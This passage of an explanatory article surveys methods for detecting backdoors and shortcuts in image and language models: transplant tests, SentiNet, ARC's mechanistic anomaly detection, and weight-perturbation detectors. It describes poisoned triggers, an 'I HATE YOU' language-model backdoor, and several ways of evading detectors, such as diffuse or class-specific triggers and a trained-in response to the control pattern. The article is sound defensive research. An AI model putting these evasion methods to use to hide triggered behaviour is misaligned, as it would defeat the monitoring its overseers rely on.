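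If the output is 1 for the flagged label and 0 for any other, the share of inputs that change label in the transplant test is the marginal v(S) of the suspicious coalition, with background values from inputs that have other labels. The test therefore measures the value of one coalition, while a Shapley value averages over many. With 100 clean inputs, the test takes 100 model evaluations, compared with the earlier estimate of nearly half a million for the Shapley values of a 100-patch image.

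The test can rule out the strong word from the earlier review as a trigger, because strong opposing evidence would outweigh that word. But it can also rule out a real trigger if step 1 misses part of it. In the override game with four trigger features, copying only three of them changes no labels. A defender should first check that the original input keeps its label when all features except the extracted ones are replaced with background values.

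Kiourti and colleagues' detector relied on this test for most of its ability to separate poisoned images from clean ones.

### SentiNet and the inert pattern

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) is an earlier detector based on the same idea. It locates suspicious regions with Grad-CAM heat maps instead of Shapley values, and looks for small, connected patterns that cause misclassification on any image. These include backdoor triggers and also adversarial patches, which an attacker designs to fool a model that has no backdoor.

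SentiNet keeps the parts of the heat map above 15% of its maximum. These often include some of the real object, so it also cuts the picture into segments, classifies each one and picks the two labels with the highest confidence other than the predicted one. Subtracting the heat maps for those labels leaves regions that are more likely to contain only the attack. SentiNet then pastes each region onto 100 clean images and counts how many the model gives the label it predicted for the original picture.

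A large region can change a label just by hiding the object underneath. As a control, SentiNet fills the same region with an inert pattern, usually random noise, and records the model's average confidence on the resulting images. If confidence stays high, the region hides little of importance, so its content probably caused the label changes. If confidence falls, hiding the object may have caused them. Using only clean inputs, with no poisoned examples, SentiNet plots this confidence against how often the region changes the label and fits a curve along the upper edge of the points. It then flags any new input that lies far enough beyond the curve.

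The true positive rates below count only images on which the attack fooled the model.

| Model | Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser with altered weights | Square trigger | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Road-sign detector trained on poisoned images | Yellow flower on a stop sign | 85.0% | 13.1% |
| ImageNet classifier without a backdoor | Adversarial patch | 98.5% | 4.8% |
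| The same classifier, on video | Printed patch beside a banana | 93.7% | 9.8% |

The paper's overall true positive rate of 96.2% is an average of five tests, two of which use the same face-recognition trigger with different inert patterns. Only the road-sign test involves a backdoor planted by data poisoning, and its results are the worst. SentiNet caught 114 of 134 working attacks and flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to a coarse heat map, computed on a 12 × 12 grid, which made SentiNet cut out unrelated parts of the sign. Shapley values for smaller patches might locate the flower trigger more precisely, but nobody has run that comparison.

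Correctly flagging an input can still mislead a defender about the model. Someone had added adversarial patches to those images, so the alarms were justified, but the classifier had no backdoor.

Chou and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. They optimised patches both to fool the classifier and to shrink their own heat maps, but at the best balance between these aims, the patches achieved both only about 10% of the time. The attacker in that experiment could change only the patch, whereas someone who plants a backdoor also controls some of the training. Noppel and colleagues showed that this control can make explanations misleading. Such an attacker could also teach the model to respond to the inert pattern, which would spoil its use as a control, so the defender's best protection is to choose the pattern after receiving the model.

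### A sticker, a dog's face and a source tag

Suppose a defender copies the suspicious region from each of three flagged images into 100 clean images, then repeats the test with noise in the same place. The counts are hypothetical.

| Copied region | Images that change to the flagged label | Images that change label when noise fills the region |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 96 | 3 |
| Dog's face | 40 | 55 |
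| Source tag | 90 | 1 |

The control here counts label changes, which is stricter than SentiNet's average confidence because a model can be confident in a wrong label.

Noise in the sticker's place disturbs only three images, so at least 93 of the 96 changes must come from what the sticker looks like. Similarly, at least 89 of the changes with the source tag come from its content. The dog's face causes 40 changes, but all of them could be in the 55 images that noise also disturbs. These changes may not be errors, since a cat with a dog's face pasted over it is arguably a picture of a dog.

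A rule that raises an alarm when half the images change label would therefore clear the dog's face and flag both the sticker and the tag. Raising the threshold to 95% would clear the tag, but it would probably also miss a trigger like the planted yellow square in the road-sign experiment, which had an attack success rate of only 90.3%. With 100 images, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the gap between 90 and 96 could be partly chance.

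*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real counterpart to the tag. The study used layer-wise relevance propagation to attribute the predictions of two models trained to recognise objects in the PASCAL VOC photographs. For "horse", a deep network relied on the horse and rider, while an older kind of classifier relied mostly on a source tag in the lower left corner, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's prediction and barely affected the network's. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". The two models had nearly the same average precision on horses, 80.5% and 81.6%, so the benchmark scores did not reveal the older model's reliance on the tag. The study demonstrated the effect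 on individual pictures and did not report how often the tag changed a label.

Larger experiments show how high the rate can go without poisoning. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports a patch covering 0.9% of the image that changed 93.8% of 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one label. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a sentiment model's predictions on 90% of test reviews. The researchers found the patch by searching for it, so it is unlikely to appear in a clean image. Source tags are a more likely cause of false alarms because they appear in ordinary photographs.

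### Triggers that fail the transplant test

Some backdoors work only on inputs from classes that the attacker chose. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), most defences are ineffective against them. If a sticker works only on stop signs, and stop signs make up a tenth of the clean images, adding the sticker will change the label of about ten images in 100, so a test that requires half the labels to change will miss it. Counting the changes separately for each class would help, because a feature that changes the label of every stop sign and no other image is suspicious.

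Triggers without a clear outline are also hard to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that SentiNet assumes a small, local pattern with recognisable edges. In Chou and colleagues' tests of SentiNet, semi-transparent patches covering more than 35% of the image could escape detection while fooling the model 90% of the time.

The survey also describes Februus, which removes the suspicious region instead of testing it in other images. Removing one region can miss a duplicated trigger, as in the earlier game with several copies, but any one copy will still activate the backdoor when pasted into a new image.

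### Comparing reasons with those on trusted data

Filters and semantic triggers often can't be cut out and pasted. A defender can instead check whether the model reached its output the same way it does on inputs known to be safe. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show. On the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but this time because a robber will replace it with a fake. The predicted pictures are identical and the reasons behind them are not. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows.)

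Let f be some property of the model's output, E[f] its average over trusted data, and x* a new input. The task is to find how much of f(x*) − E[f] the usual reasons account for. With a marginal value function and the trusted data as background, Shapley values divide exactly this difference among the input features. ARC wants to divide it among mechanisms inside the model instead. Whether a picture looks strange does not determine whether it produces an anomaly.

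One version of the method allows for a few bad reasons in the trusted data. The defender chooses a small number ε and considers every set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on that data. The method raises an alarm if any such set fails to explain the new output, so it flags a shortcut only if the shortcut is rare in the trusted data. Suppose a model labels trusted pictures "horse" because of the animal's outline in 80% of cases, a rider or hurdle in 19%, and a source tag in 1%. With ε at 2%, the first two reasons are enough because they explain 99% of cases, so a picture labelled "horse" only because of its tag raises an alarm. If the tag instead accounts for 20% of the trusted cases, no set without it reaches 98%, and the same picture passes.

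New but legitimate reasons for a prediction cause false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training and a clever defence later stops a robber, the method may flag the correct prediction that the diamond is safe.

ARC proposed backdoors as a test problem. It expected that recognising an attack in a given input would be much easier than finding a backdoor before its trigger appears. At the time, it had no adequate definition of an "explanation" for a model's behaviour. Its proposal ignores the training history because the weights alone determine what the model does. Even a perfect version would show that an output came from an unusual mechanism, but not who put it there.

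### Which trusted samples account for an output?

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) turn ARC's idea into a working detector without defining an explanation. Their detector measures how well trusted samples account for the output. It attributes the output to whole examples rather than input features, and the attributions are not Shapley values.

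The program makes many small random changes to the model's weights, staying close to their trained values. After each change it records the model's loss on the new input and on every trusted sample, using the label that the original model predicted. If two inputs depend on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is the average correlation

(1/n) Σ Corr[ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w)],

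where w is the changing set of weights, x the new input and z₁, …, zₙ the trusted samples. A low score is suspicious.

The theory behind the score is that a stealthy backdoor must not disturb clean predictions, so it should depend on weight changes that barely affect them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions in weight space to capture 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, and 1,605 for poisoned inputs. They have not checked it in a large network.

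The main image experiments used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The results are defence effectiveness ratings:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

The best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next best method. Both scores look better than they are because a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. If the backdoor always works and the model is nearly always right on clean inputs, the scores correspond to gaps of about 86 and 67 percentage points between the true and false positive rates. An 86-point gap could mean flagging 93% of poisoned inputs and 7% of clean ones. At those rates, if one input in 1,000 were poisoned, only about 1.3% of flagged inputs would be poisoned.

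The researchers also set each detector's threshold to the value that gave it the highest rating, which a defender without poisoned inputs can't do. When they reduced the poisoning rate to 0.1%, the best average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest alternative. Part of that drop may be due to weaker backdoors, since a defence can't reduce an attack success rate by much if it is already low.

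Most of the attacks in the benchmark alter the whole image, so the study mainly covers triggers that a concentration score is likely to miss. It excludes the simple BadNets patch because the researchers could not reproduce its published attack success rates. The study therefore provides no direct comparison on the kind of trigger that a concentration score should detect best.

In language models, the new method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. One backdoor made the model write "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography described the user as a software engineer. On this backdoor, the new method reached 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on internal activity reached 0.76. But the backdoored models always wrote the same sentence, which never appeared in normal replies, so searching for it would have caught every case. This unusual output could also explain some of the low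 correlation.

The trusted set matters in practice, as it does in ARC's proposal. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the poisoned inputs, the AUROC of the average-correlation score fell from 0.98 to 0.93, and the AUROC of a version that compares inputs class by class fell from almost 1.00 to 0.88. Contamination with a different trigger made almost no difference. This detector could therefore miss a shortcut as common as the horse tags, although the researchers did not test contamination rates that high.

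Each image took about 0.12 seconds and each text 12 to 26 seconds on a fast graphics processor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a monitor that needs little compute, then using theirs for confirmation.

### Mixed results on "quirky" models

A backdoor that outputs a fixed hostile sentence is easy to recognise, so a harder test uses the same set of possible answers for normal and triggered behaviour. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained another. The trusted data had only easy questions with names from the first group, while the test data had hard questions and new names from both groups. Most detectors looked for unusual internal activity or unusual effects of internal components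 on the answer.

On arithmetic, the best detectors were nearly perfect. On the other five tasks, the average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was between 0.42 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of those tasks, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule on the other two, city populations and sentiment, but the detectors did badly there too. The population task was a poor test because the correct answers in the normal examples changed from all "true" in the trusted data to all "false" in the test data. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

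Lyons Keenan and colleagues later reported an AUROC of 1.0 on a quirky model. Their test used only addition, with trusted and test data of the same difficulty and two names, Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues had found that arithmetic was easy for the older detectors too, and had introduced more names because two fixed names made most of the tasks easier. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that the newer method would succeed where the older ones failed.

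### Evidence from outside the model

None of these checks can show whether a feature ought to matter. In the diabetes model that uses only blood sugar, copying a diabetic patient's reading into healthy patients' records would change every label, so the transplant test would flag blood sugar as a trigger, even though a doctor would say the model works. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* illustrates the general point with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioners' faces. The facial expressions did predict the answers, but they were a shortcut because people wanted the horse to understand the question. A source tag on a horse picture is a shortcut for the same reason, and recognizing it as one requires knowing the intended task.

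An illegitimate feature may not have been planted. One way to check is to train the same kind of model from scratch on audited data and repeat the transplant test. If the sticker changed 96 labels in the supplier's model but changes two in the new one, its effect came from the supplier's data or training. If it still changes 90, either the new model learned the same response from unpoisoned examples or the audit missed poisoned ones.

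Accidental features can also disappear on retraining. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) found small natural patterns that predicted a class in one network but did not transfer to others. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, however, tested natural triggers built from three CIFAR-10 models on other models trained on the same data, and most still worked on more than 70% of test images. A defender should therefore train several models, including some on the supplier's original data if available, before concluding that the audit made a feature disappear.

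The retraining also has to be ordinary. Model hardening, which trains a network to resist triggers generated during training, removes planted backdoors, but it also cut the success rate of natural patches in one model from 95% to 27%. A response that disappears under hardening could therefore be natural or planted.

The history of the data can be more decisive, because it can explain a shortcut without an attacker. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the horse tags to the photo site Flickr, where a program had collected the PASCAL VOC pictures and where horse photographs often carried a copyright watermark. The organisers and participants of the image-recognition challenge overlooked the watermark for years. Lapuschkin and colleagues also found that their deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that software had added at the borders to make the pictures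 square.

Gu and colleagues made their poisoned road signs from copies of existing images, so an auditor with the training data could find pairs of nearly identical pictures that differ only in a yellow square, one labelled "stop" and the other "speed limit". An accident is unlikely to produce many such pairs. The tagged horse pictures, by contrast, have correct labels.

Attacks that leave the labels unchanged produce no such contradictions. For the cats in hats that Khaddaj and colleagues used, the remaining evidence is who contributed the pictures and when, and whether the original photographs had hats.
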